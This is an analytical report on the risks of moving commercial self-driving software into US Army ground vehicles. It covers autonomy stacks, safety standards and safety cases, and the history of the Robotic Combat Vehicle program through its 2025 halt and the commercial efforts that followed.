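# Risks of Moving Commercial Self-Driving Software into Military Ground Vehicles

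## How commercial self-driving software works and how its safety is argued

An autonomy stack is all the software that drives a vehicle, from reading the sensors to commanding the steering and brakes. Companies developed these stacks for highway trucks, robotaxis and off-road machines, and the US Army is now buying them for its own trucks, squad vehicles and combat robots. In August 2025 it signed agreements worth about $15.5 million with Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI to put their software in infantry squad vehicles. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) quotes an Army manager who said one purpose was to "assess the reliability of commercial autonomy". The Army had spent years writing its own stack, the Robotic Technology Kernel, which ran into delays and doubts. In Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative*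 (2025), Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, whose office was equipping two platoons of ground robots, explained that the Army changed course because it wanted "the best of industry", since it would need those companies in the long run. Industry also has money to invest. In a briefing covered by Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, who runs the Army's new autonomy office, put venture investment in defense and dual-use technology at $49 billion for 2025, double the 2023 figure.

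The companies supply safety evidence with their code, and much of that evidence comes from public roads. Whether it still applies to a military vehicle depends on how the software works and what the software relies on.

### One braking decision

Suppose a robotaxi is doing 50 km/h down a city street when a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans, 30 metres ahead.

A self-driving vehicle first detects changes around it through its sensors. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, and radar measures distance and speed using radio waves. The data from these sensors are always incomplete and noisy. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that some radar pulses never produce a return, every sensor has a limited range, and objects can be hidden behind other objects. The sensors may therefore be unable to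 detect a pedestrian behind a van until the person steps into view.

The stack also tracks where the car is. Satellite positioning gives a rough fix, and wheel and motion sensors fill in the movement between fixes. Most robotaxi stacks then match the lidar or camera data against a detailed map that the company made in advance, which can place the car to within about ten centimetres. The map also supplies facts that are hard to get from the sensors, such as where the lanes and kerbs are and what the speed limit is.

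Perception is the part of the software that turns camera, lidar and radar data into a description of the surroundings. Neural networks trained on large sets of labelled examples mark out a shape and label it, for instance, a pedestrian. A tracker links the shape from one frame to the next to estimate its speed and heading, and a prediction step sets out several paths the person might take over the next few seconds, each with a probability. Errors in perception can affect every later step. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. Its tracker held on to the front half of the bus and ignored the detected back half, and the car drove into the back half.

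Planning is the part of the stack that chooses a path and speed from that description. A typical planner generates many candidate trajectories, discards those that come too close to somebody's predicted path, and scores the rest. Swerving left would put the robotaxi into oncoming traffic, so hard braking in lane scores best. Control then turns the chosen speed profile into brake pressure and steering angle, measures how the car responds and corrects. The whole loop runs again many times a second. (Some newer stacks use a single neural network for most of this, which makes the steps harder to test one at a time.)

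Whether the car stops in time is arithmetic. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite, and a the deceleration. Take a speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on dry asphalt. The car needs about 21 metres and stops with nine to spare. On loose gravel the tyres might manage half that deceleration. The distance then grows to nearly 35 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. No component has broken. The car was going too fast for the ground, at a speed that would have been safe on asphalt.

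### What a public road supplies

The industry takes most of its vocabulary from an engineering body, SAE International. Its "on-road" means publicly accessible roadways that serve every kind of road user, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Such roads come with a good deal that a stack takes for granted:

- A map, made in advance. Companies also use it as a fence, by leaving out streets where they do not want the vehicle to go.
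- Lanes. SAE gives the example of a highway feature that needs visible lane lines. It can bridge a short worn stretch with the digital map or by following the car in front, but if the lines stay hidden it asks the person on board to take over.
- Traffic rules. They narrow down what everyone else is likely to do next, which makes prediction workable. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called on-road autonomy "very much rules-based" in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025), and added that different vendors are good at driving off-road. There the software has to estimate traversability: whether, and at what cost, a given vehicle can cross a given patch of ground.
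- Satellite positioning that nobody is interfering with.
- A data link to the company. When a vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, a distant employee can advise it. Koopman and Widen recount a mass stranding of robotaxis that observers blamed on a concert: the crowd had overloaded the mobile network, though the event was not even on the street where the cars stopped.
- Other drivers who do not want a crash. Prediction software learns from recordings of ordinary traffic, in which people mostly brake, give way and keep their distance, even when they break the rules. Somebody trying to trap or ram the vehicle hardly appears in those recordings.

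### Limits, stops and takeovers

Engineers specify the conditions they are designing for (roads, weather, speed, traffic) in an operational design domain. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, so the concept fits Army use. The target operating domain, which the 2023 standard ISO 34503 calls the "target operational domain", is the set of conditions the vehicle will actually meet in use. Connected Automated Driving's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024) notes that it may include conditions outside the design domain. A robotaxi company can keep the two domains close by choosing its streets and suspending service in storms. An army has less control because its routes depend on the mission and the enemy.

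The vehicle also has to stay inside its design domain. Koopman and Widen observe that older safety engineering often left this to human judgement, such as a pilot's decision not to fly in extreme weather. Without a driver, the job falls to the software by default. It may have to refuse to start a trip, and it needs an acceptably safe response when conditions change without warning during one.

That response is usually to stop the vehicle. SAE defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. On SAE's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, a Level 3 system may need a person to bring the vehicle to that condition. A Level 4 system must do so on its own, for instance by switching on the hazard lights, parking on the shoulder and calling for help.

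The definition covers only crash risk, and incidents in San Francisco show how narrow that is. Emergency responders there reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen note that such incidents often involve no dangerous driving. A vehicle that cannot handle a situation may stop and block a fire engine. The manoeuvre meant to bring the vehicle to a safe stop can also do harm. One robotaxi braked hard but struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over, dragging the victim underneath. Stopping may be the most dangerous option for a supply truck within reach of an enemy drone.

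An intervention occurs when a person takes over from the software or the software hands control back. Developers often quote miles per intervention as a measure of progress, but the figure is easy to misread. Under SAE's definitions, a remote assistant only gives information or advice while the software keeps driving, whereas in teleoperation a person drives the vehicle from a distance over a communications link. A vehicle could therefore receive advice twenty times in a day and log no interventions.

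### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The wording most of the industry uses comes from Defence Standard 00-56, a British military document. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes three components of a safety case, which are claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. A large claim splits into smaller ones until a piece of evidence directly supports each of the smallest.

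In the braking example, the claim might be that the robotaxi, at 50 km/h, does not hit a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. That claim depends on three smaller ones: perception detects the person within a few tenths of a second, the brakes respond promptly, and the tyres deliver 7 m/s². Recorded drives might support the first, bench tests the second and track runs the third. On gravel, the claim about the tyres is false, but the reasoning that connects the claims still holds. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound only if the premises are also true. Moving the software to new terrain can therefore make a safety case unsound while leaving it valid. An Army engineer could reuse the structure of a company's argument but would have to check each premise.

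*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), splits the top claim of the safety argument in two. The system must be sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and it must remain so outside it, whether a human has taken control as planned or the vehicle has strayed. A robotaxi company can often keep the second part small, because a vehicle with a good map in a quiet suburb rarely strays. Where the target operating domain reaches well beyond the design domain, the second part could be most of the argument.

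### Three standards

Commercial safety cases lean on three standards in particular. None of their scope statements excludes military vehicles.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers faults such as a dead camera, a hung processor or a software defect that releases the brakes. Developers identify the hazards these faults could cause, rate each one for severity, exposure and how far a driver could control the outcome, and reduce the risk according to that rating. The standard's scope excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well the system drives when nothing is broken. The 2018 edition is current, and a draft of its successor went to ballot on 14 October 2026.

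ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as the gravel or the articulated bus. Developers search for "triggering conditions", circumstances in which the specification is incomplete or the sensors and algorithms are not good enough, and keep working until the remaining risk is reasonable. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is still current, though ISO opened a working draft of the next edition, with the same scope, in July 2026. Both texts exclude cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, so an enemy who tries to fool the sensors seems to fall outside the standard.

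UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers the whole safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists many things that might go wrong, and the developer must argue that the risk is acceptable despite each of them. The third edition, published in March 2023 and still current, added autonomous trucks (UL, 2023).

UL's scope comes closest to military conditions. It covers misleading sensor data and malicious physical acts, and its examples include a vehicle sent into an open field with cows, hay bales and no lane markings, and a crowd at a fire with falling debris and small explosions. A developer may exclude such conditions from the design domain, but must then show that the exclusion is safe. In UL's example, the developer excludes snow, arguing that a vehicle caught in unforecast snow can stop in its lane, and that snow is so rare in the deployment location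 that the occasional stop adds little risk. That argument no longer holds if the vehicle is moved to a place where snow is common.

UL 4600 does not cover whether a human supervisor or teleoperator can keep the vehicle safe, and it requires little more than a plan for information security. These gaps matter as much to the Army as what the standard covers. Rasch told Breaking Defense that he wants one operator to control four robots, but a company could fully conform to UL 4600 without showing that one soldier can do that safely.

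Even without a military exclusion, the two ISO standards do not clearly cover every military vehicle, because they apply to "series production road vehicles". That category may well include an Army truck on a commercial chassis, but it hardly fits a tracked combat robot. ISO 26262 includes a procedure for connecting its work to applications outside its scope, which military engineers could build on. Wagner and Carlan already combine the civilian standards with MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's own hazard-analysis method.

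### The evidence companies offer

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must supply the usual kinds of evidence, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists as simulation, track tests, real-world trials, audited safety management and monitoring after deployment. There is no single test to pass. A co-chair of the drafting group said at a session in March that the texts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A military buyer therefore has to weigh each kind of evidence separately rather than rely on the certificate alone.

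Miles driven are the most persuasive kind of evidence and the slowest to collect. If a fleet has a chance p of a fatal crash in any one mile, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. American roads see roughly one death per hundred million miles, so a company would need some 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95 percent confident of doing no worse. The calculation assumes that future miles resemble past ones and that the software stays the same. Koopman and Widen add that a fair human baseline is hard to establish even in a city, although Waymo and Cruise, two robotaxi companies, made the comparison with human drivers central to their public case. There is no such baseline for driving on a tank trail under fire, and those miles would not resemble the ones already driven.

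Simulation lets engineers run rare and dangerous situations thousands of times, but the results are only as accurate as the models of sensors, ground and people. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to address the effects of imprecise simulation models. The Army could reuse a company's simulator, but it couldn't reuse the old results if all the simulated drivers behaved like commuters.

Component tests measure things like perception failure rates and sensor malfunctions. Wagner and Carlan class these as leading indicators, which developers can measure before deployment. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, near hits and traffic violations, accumulate only as a fleet grows. How well component test results transfer to a military vehicle depends on the component. A test showing that a backup computer takes over when the main one fails should still hold if heat and vibration stay within the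 tested range. A detection rate measured on pedestrians in street clothes does not apply to soldiers in camouflage lying in grass, so that rate would need a new measurement.

Evidence about the development process includes audits, engineering rigour and safety culture. Wagner and Carlan devote a full branch of their argument to it, because a new fleet has too little crash data to prove its own safety. This evidence probably carries over to military work better than the other kinds listed, since the same engineers can follow the same procedures. It is also the most indirect, because a careful company can still misjudge how its software will handle gravel.

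Monitoring in service is meant to catch problems that the other evidence missed. Wagner and Carlan attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case, so that a bad reading shows that a claim is false. They expect the operator to find the cause and, if necessary, ground the fleet in the meantime. This requires a steady flow of data from the vehicles and someone with the authority to withdraw them. A robotaxi company has both, but a military unit under orders to keep its radios silent sends no data until the mission is over, and a commander who is short of ammunition may not agree to withdraw the trucks.

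## The Robotic Combat Vehicle, 2019 to 2025

The Robotic Combat Vehicle was to be an uncrewed armoured vehicle that would drive ahead of the Army's tanks and troop carriers and meet the enemy first. The Army worked on it from 2019 until May 2025 but never put it into production. For nearly all of that time, the Army planned to use its own autonomy software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, while companies with commercial autonomy software argued that theirs was further along. In 2024 both kinds of software performed poorly, though on different terrain.

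The Army had already spent $21.8 billion in 2020 dollars on a similar idea, a family of light crewed and autonomous vehicles called Future Combat Systems, before cancelling it in 2009. In *Next Generation Combat Vehicles* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists overly ambitious requirements and immature technology among the causes of the cancellation.

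### Three sizes, then one

The Army began with three sizes of Robotic Combat Vehicle. Its January 2019 campaign plan specified each size's weight range, how it would travel by air and how much losing one would matter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025).

| Size | Weight | Transport | Weapons | Loss in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
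| Light | up to 10 tons | one per helicopter | self-defence systems, anti-tank missiles or recoilless weapons | expected and acceptable |
| Medium | 10 to 20 tons | one per C-130 aircraft | enough to defeat light and medium armour | more survivable than the light vehicle |
| Heavy | 20 to 30 tons | two per C-17 aircraft | enough to defeat any known enemy armoured vehicle | as survivable as a crewed vehicle |

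The robots would scout ahead of crewed vehicles or guard their flanks. Operators would ride in crewed vehicles nearby, and the Army hoped that better navigation software would eventually let one person run several robots. As early as June 2019, officials planning the medium vehicle wanted it to use government-furnished software and to drive by teleoperation, by following waypoints, and by following a leader, according to DSIAC's *Army RFI* (2019), a notice from a Defense Department information centre.

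U.S. Army budget papers for fiscal 2020 laid out three phases of experiments. The first two would use surrogates (other vehicles standing in for the robot), and the last would use purpose-built prototypes. The planners expected these trials to stress the autonomy software and so reduce the testing that a formal program would need later. They were therefore assuming that some of the evidence would carry over to later vehicles. A result from a converted troop carrier applies to a new vehicle only if the two sense and move in much the same way.

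Soldiers ran the first experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in July and August 2020. From two control vehicles based on the Bradley troop carrier, they manoeuvred four surrogates built on the older M113. Roque reported in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* that the map display "blew away" the Army because it let soldiers see where their robots were. The software that picks out targets for the gunner worked while the vehicle stood still, but not yet on the move. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who led the effort, called the experiment "100% successful because we learned", a standard almost any experiment would meet. He said in Shephard's *Recent trials help RCV thinking to evolve* that mixing crewed and uncrewed vehicles would make a formation more effective once certain technologies matured, first among them assured wireless control. The Army also asked industry for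 ways to lighten the operators' mental load, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Lessons Learned To Date On Robotic Combat Vehicle Effort*. Wireless control and mental load were both still problems four years later.

Light and medium prototypes from QinetiQ and Textron followed, and soldiers took the light one to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, in the summer of 2023. That August the Army postponed the medium vehicle, and by March 2024 it had merged the sizes into one vehicle on a common chassis. Four companies (McQ, Textron Systems, General Dynamics Land Systems and Oshkosh Defense) shared about $24.7 million to build two prototypes each by August 2024 (U.S. Army, *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*). The Army meant to choose one of the companies in early 2025, decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip the first unit a year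 later.

That competition covered only the vehicle. The Army was buying or building the software, the weapons and the radios separately.

### The Kernel and the eight companies

Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* reports that engineers at the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center had worked on the Kernel for more than twelve years, with help from industry and government laboratories. It got its first real test only in 2023, at a base in Kuwait. For the article, the outlet spoke to more than a dozen people in the Army and industry in mid-2024.

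The Army was meanwhile paying for a possible alternative. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, ran a project called Ground Vehicle Autonomous Pathways and chose eight companies for it, according to Defense Daily's *Army, DIU Tap Eight Firms To Work On Autonomy Software*. Forterra, Neya Systems, Overland AI and Kodiak Robotics, which came from highway trucking, worked on navigation. Applied Intuition and Scale AI worked on machine learning, and Anduril and Palantir worked on integrating the software. Industry sources told Breaking Defense they could see no plan for getting any of this work into the combat vehicle. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, the program executive for ground combat systems, conceded that they had a right to be confused but said the Army did have a plan, which was to review each investment periodically and keep what was useful for the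 Kernel's "library".

The two sides disagreed less about maturity than the tone of the dispute suggests. Companies complained that the Army was passing over more mature software. One source asked, "Can the government build a self-driving car?" and whether the commercial industry could build something better. In response, Army officials did not claim that the Kernel was better. Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman, who was then setting requirements for the vehicle, said it would not be as autonomous as the Army wanted but that soldiers should start experimenting with it anyway. One industry source thought this could end with soldiers throwing away "garbage" robots. The Army's case for its own code rested mainly on what would happen after the purchase.

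The first issue was price. Dean and one industry source objected to buying software as a service because the government would have to pay every time it wanted a change. Another industry source answered that the Army was calling commercial software too expensive without having run a competition or asked for prices at volume. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but a competition would have addressed Dean's objection only if bidders had also priced later changes, because the price of the first licence is little guide to later costs once only one company can edit the code.

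Ownership was harder to settle. The Army considered buying single algorithms outright, for a one-time payment, and adding them to the Kernel. Some companies refused to sell on those terms because they did not want their work inside what one source called a flawed initiative. Buying algorithms separately is also risky for engineering reasons. A company tunes its planning software to the mistakes its own perception software makes, and it gathers safety evidence on the two together. If the Army moved the planner into the Kernel, the planner would receive a different description of the world, with different errors, and most of the evidence about how it drives would have to be collected again.

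The Army also wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. Dean wanted a toolkit of behaviours that the Army could move from one robot to another, with each tool perhaps coming from a different firm, and said "our intent is not to buy a complete turnkey toolkit from one company". The companies objected that this made the Army integrator, supplier and buyer at once, which left it judging its own product. They could also point to the legal preference for commercial products where feasible, and to a long-range howitzer, also developed in-house, that the Army had stopped work on earlier that year. The Senate Armed Services Committee sided with the companies, noting that several commercial products already offered "advanced ground autonomy" and urging the Army to reexamine its funding of the Kernel.

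Most of the companies' statements come from unnamed people whose employers stood to gain if the Kernel ended, and Dean was defending a program. The tests are better evidence than the companies' statements or Dean's, though the public accounts of them give little detail.

### Speed bumps and bridges

In spring 2024, Army trucks running an updated Kernel drove in convoy on Saudi highways. They drove well enough until the radar or lidar detected something like a speed bump or a bridge ahead, which the software classified as an obstacle. The trucks then stopped or dropped out of robotic mode. "From a software standpoint, there's a lot of, kind of, bugs," Capt. Nathan Amos told Breaking Defense. Amos thought many of the errors would not have occurred if the software and hardware had been properly synchronized, and he still thought the technology could save lives.

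The Army had made the drive easy. Every truck had a safety operator behind the wheel, speeds were low, and escort vehicles came along. The bridges and speed bumps were ordinary too, and probably caused trouble because of how the sensors work. Many vehicle radars measure height poorly, so a steel bridge over the road can look like an obstacle on it. A speed bump appears in lidar data as a ridge of points above the surface, much as a fallen log does. A robotaxi company can mark every bridge and bump on its map beforehand. The companies' claim to be ahead therefore looks plausible on roads like these, although nobody seems to have published a test of their software on the same roads.

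The trucks' response to the mistake matters as much as the mistake. Software that is unsure what lies ahead has to choose between stopping and driving on. Let p be the probability that the object is a real obstacle, H the cost of hitting it and S the cost of a needless stop. Driving on costs pH on average, and stopping costs (1 − p)S. Stopping is the better choice when

p > S / (S + H)

A needless stop on a city street causes a few seconds' delay and some hooting. If hitting something real is 1,000 times as bad as that, the vehicle should stop for anything with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being real. If the convoy is within reach of enemy artillery and a needless stop becomes 250 times as bad, the threshold rises to 20 percent. These figures are invented, but the same perception software, with the same confidence that an obstacle is real, should stop a vehicle far less readily under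 fire than on a city street.

S rises that much because a stopped truck endangers the others. If ten trucks drive at 40 km/h with 100 metres between one front bumper and the next, the column stretches over 900 metres and no single shell can hit more than one or two of them. If the lead truck halts for a bridge and the rest close up to 25 metres apart, all ten are standing within 225 metres of road about a minute later. If a truck in the middle halts instead, those ahead may drive on and split the convoy in two. Someone then has to take over the halted truck, and if it has no driver, that requires a radio link or a soldier on foot. An enemy could also learn that the trucks stop at bridges and speed bumps, then find the bridges on a map or send one man with a shovel to build a speed bump.

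Michael Cadieux, who directed the Ground Vehicle Systems Center, confirmed the faults and said the team was refining which scenarios should make a truck stop or hand control back. A list of scenarios can remove the false alarms over bridges, but S is hard to supply this way, because a truck should halt for an unexplained object at the gate of a friendly base and perhaps accelerate when it meets the same object a few kilometres further on. The software would need information about the threat, which a commercial truck's sensors do not measure.

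The Kernel was government code, but commercial stacks carry the same hazard. Their minimal risk condition is a stop, and their developers set the thresholds for stopping on streets where a stop usually does little harm. A low collision rate on public roads results partly from that choice. If the Army raises the threshold so that trucks keep moving under fire, the trucks will hit more real obstacles than one would expect from the civilian record, and the Army can't use that record to estimate how many more.

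The Army kept the Kernel for the combat vehicle but was already looking at alternatives for its trucks. It was phasing out the leader-follower system used in the Saudi test. Higgins (2023) reported in *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* that in December 2023 the Army had ordered four prototypes each from Robotic Research, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics for $14.8 million.

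### Off the road

A combat vehicle spends much of its time off-road, where the commercial advantage was much less clear. In June 2024 the Army held an off-road autonomy software assessment. This may have been the demonstration that Dean had asked the four Pathways navigation companies to give at Fort Cavazos, Texas, that summer. The Congressional Research Service quotes an official's conclusion that the Army was making progress, but "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". The Army planned a second evaluation for that December.

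One sentence from an unnamed official, without scores or a description of the course, is weak evidence. The official's employer also owned the rival product, the Kernel, but a wish to protect it does not explain the remark very well, because the Army later abandoned the Kernel and hired commercial firms. The verdict is also technically plausible, because off-road software must judge whether tall grass hides a ditch, and millions of highway miles contain almost no examples of that decision. The companies' claim to maturity seems to have been sounder on roads than off them. However, the verdict dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what the same companies can do at the end of 2026.

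In November, Dean said at a web event that the current technology was "not that great" and required "a lot of interventions where the soldier has to step in" (Minadeo, 2024, *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*). He was probably referring at least in part to the Kernel, since it was the core of the vehicle's software. But "the current technology" could also include commercial products, so it would be a mistake to read his criticism as applying to either alone.

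How many interventions are too many depends on how many robots a soldier has to watch. Suppose one operator supervises four robots, each robot needs help every ten minutes, and each intervention takes two minutes. The operator would handle 24 interventions an hour, which would take 48 minutes. That leaves little slack, and when two robots get stuck at once, one has to sit still until the operator is free. A driver with one vehicle might merely be annoyed by an intervention every five minutes, but at that rate an operator with four robots would have 96 minutes of work to do each hour.

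### Driving by radio

If the software could not do the driving, soldiers would have to do it from a distance. The Army had planned for teleoperation as a backup, and a demonstration at Fort Irwin in early 2024, part of the Project Convergence exercise, showed how many soldiers it would require. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* describes five soldiers running two robots from one control vehicle, with one soldier driving the vehicle and two teams of two each operating a robot. At that ratio, eight robots need twenty soldiers. Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch's later goal of one operator for four robots would cut that to two.

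The five soldiers also had to stay close to the robot, even though its purpose was to go where soldiers should not. The radio link held over 1,000 to 2,000 metres in open country, but the distance could shrink to 500 metres among trees or buildings. Many anti-tank missiles fly four kilometres or more, so an enemy who could see the robot could often reach the people controlling it. Norman said that control vehicles inside direct-fire range were "very vulnerable" and that the Army needed to get its soldiers further back.

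A robot's range depends partly on the quality of its driving software. A remote driver needs live video, which takes far more radio capacity than occasional position reports. As distance or foliage weakens the signal, the link carries less data, and the video fails first. A robot that can drive itself for ten minutes may send almost nothing in that time. Norman wanted robots and control vehicles to go nearly silent for parts of a mission, partly because the rest of the force needs the same network. Poor autonomy therefore shortened the distance at which a given radio was useful, and better radios could not fully solve the problem.

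Silvus Technologies, whose radios the prototypes had used since 2020, suggested signal processing across several antennas, which can help a transmission get round buildings and through leaves. It also suggested mesh networks, in which every radio passes on its neighbours' messages, so the operator does not need a direct line to the robot. Both methods extend the link, but it remains limited, and an enemy can still jam it, as both armies in Ukraine do.

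Satellites remove most of the distance problem and replace it with delay. Dean worried that a satellite link could bring more than about 250 milliseconds of latency, which would trouble soldiers trying to control robots from a vehicle moving at 20 mph. For a robot keeping pace, the arithmetic is short. Twenty miles per hour is 8.9 metres per second, and

8.9 m/s × 0.25 s ≈ 2.2 m

so the robot travels about 2.2 metres before the operator's correction to what the camera saw can take effect, and that is before adding the operator's own reaction time. The light vehicle could be at most 88 inches wide, also about 2.2 metres. The error is roughly one vehicle width, measured along the direction of travel. In a straight line it lengthens the stopping distance by the same amount, which is tolerable. Steering is worse. The operator sees the robot drifting left and turns right, sees no change for a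 quarter of a second and turns further, and by the time the picture catches up the robot has swung too far. Dean used the word "overcorrect" for this.

How likely such a delay is depends on the satellite. A signal takes about 240 milliseconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down. Remote driving needs one such trip for the video and another for the command, which would nearly double the 2.2 metres. Low-orbit satellites such as Starlink's are close enough to make the travel time trivial, though compressing and routing the video still take time. An Army source said they would not be "horribly hard" to add. Dean thought the delay would not matter in most tactical situations, but it would in a fast attack, when the robot is firing and a late correction could make the round hit something other than its target.

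Commercial safety evidence helps little here because UL 4600 does not cover the teleoperator's role. The Army responded by looking for missions that required less driving. Officials and industry sources proposed laying smoke, firing a line of explosives across a minefield, or parking a robot two kilometres out to watch a fixed site and fire an anti-tank missile at whatever approached. Dean admitted that laying smoke fell short of the original purpose.

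### The halt

In early March 2025 industry sources learned that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the competition, but the Army never signed the contract. It was looking for programs to cut in an 8 percent budget exercise, and on 1 May Dean wrote to staff that the vehicle "will stop development" and that the future of the software program was unknown. Breaking Defense got the gist of the email from industry and service sources and reported it in *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. One Army source said the service wanted a group of vendors with the best software people, rather than to commit to one company and pay "almost $3 million per copy".

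Those reasons concern purchasing, and nobody quoted on the decision blamed false obstacles in Saudi Arabia or the off-road assessment. But the price conflicts with the 2019 plan, in which the light robot was meant to be expendable. A $3 million vehicle is hard to treat that way, especially when it needs a crew of soldiers just behind it. The software therefore probably did influence the decision, because better autonomy would have made the same vehicle worth more.

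Buying the vehicle, software, weapons and radios separately made matters worse. Dean had defended this approach as "spreading our risks", and an Army source said that common specifications would guarantee that the parts fitted together. They might well have fitted mechanically, but Textron could win the vehicle competition before the Army knew what would drive the vehicle, how far away its operators would sit or which missions it could do. A company selling a complete driverless truck has to answer those questions together in its safety case.

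Independent findings on the vehicle are scarce. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, has chapters on more than two dozen Army programs but none on this one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* has no entry for it in the 2024, 2025 or 2026 editions. GAO reviews the costliest programs, and a development budget of just over $900 million was probably too small to qualify. Public information about the robot's driving comes mainly from officials talking to reporters, and it doesn't include the mileage or intervention rates that a robotaxi regulator could ask for.

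The Army developed the Robotic Combat Vehicle under a fast-track procedure for rapid prototyping, which exempts programs from many of the usual reviews and aims to finish within five years. In its 2025 assessment, GAO reviewed seven programs that had entered such procedures with immature technology and found that none was ready for production or fielding when the effort ended. GAO does not name the robot among them, but officials took the same risk when they planned to field a vehicle "not as autonomous" as they wanted and improve it later.

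### What replaced it

The Army asked for a cheaper vehicle almost at once. A request for information of 15 August 2025 described an Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle for under $650,000, so that the Army could buy at least four for the price of one earlier robot. Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025) lists a required payload of more than 2,200 pounds, speeds of at least 34 mph on roads and 25 mph off them, and a range of 140 miles. The Army also wanted "basic teleoperation," waypoint navigation, leader-follower driving and a sentry mode. Officials had named all of these except the sentry mode in June 2019, so the Army's demands on the software had changed little after six years of experiments.

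Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort* reports that the request was for prototypes for a "limited operational assessment" that would inform later production. In December 2025 Breaking Defense described the plans as still evolving, and no contract for the vehicle seems to have become public since. The idea may be continuing under other names. Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options*, from November 2026, still includes commercial robotic platforms among several American ground-robot efforts, and shows an uncrewed Humvee that AM General is offering for US requirements. It lists the Robotic Combat Vehicle as cancelled. Congress had added $92.5 million to a 2025 spending bill to finish prototypes of that vehicle, which the Army had stopped.

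The two robot platoons were a separate effort, which Rasch hoped would inform the Army's choices about the combat vehicle. The Army had formed its first experimental robot platoon in September 2023 from an infantry company in Georgia. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes that platoon's work with a cavalry squadron at Fort Irwin in 2024. Rasch's office then planned to field the first regular human-machine platoon in fiscal 2027, with machines rather than soldiers making first contact, according to Shephard's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. In August 2025 Rasch said a company would fit commercial software to robots the Army already owned, and that soldiers would take two platoons' worth of them through a National Training Center rotation between October and December 2026.

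That rotation would have been the most useful of these tests, because ordinary soldiers would have used military robots running commercial stacks. By December 2025 it was in doubt. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense that the acquisition chief would decide during 2026 which parts of the effort were still useful. No account of the rotation appears to have come out by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the Army postponed it, merged it with something else or dropped it.

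Miller also confirmed in December 2025 that the Kernel was finished, but the Army kept part of Dean's argument. It planned to show companies an "autonomy reference architecture", a common design for how the software layers and robots would connect, and to ask for their comments to avoid building the Kernel a second time. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a February briefing from the new autonomy office, also stresses open architecture, common software and common control. In effect, the Army is trying to own the connections and let companies own the code. That could keep it from depending on one supplier. The problem of evidence remains, because two stacks that use the same connections can still drive quite differently, and each needs testing on the vehicle that will carry it.

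The Army also now buys by task. Besides awarding the squad vehicle contracts of 2025, it chose Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI to build robots that clear a path through minefields and obstacles under fire (U.S. Army, 2026). In August 2026 it picked six vendors for robots that carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). Breaking Defense (2026) describes the stretch they must cross, between support units and the forward lines, as "treacherous". The Pentagon also scheduled a joint demonstration of ground robots for mid-October at Camp Grafton, North Dakota (Harper, 2026, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*). Narrower tasks should help by narrowing the safety case. A resupply robot that follows the same track every night needs evidence about that track, rather than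 about nearly everything a general-purpose combat vehicle might encounter.

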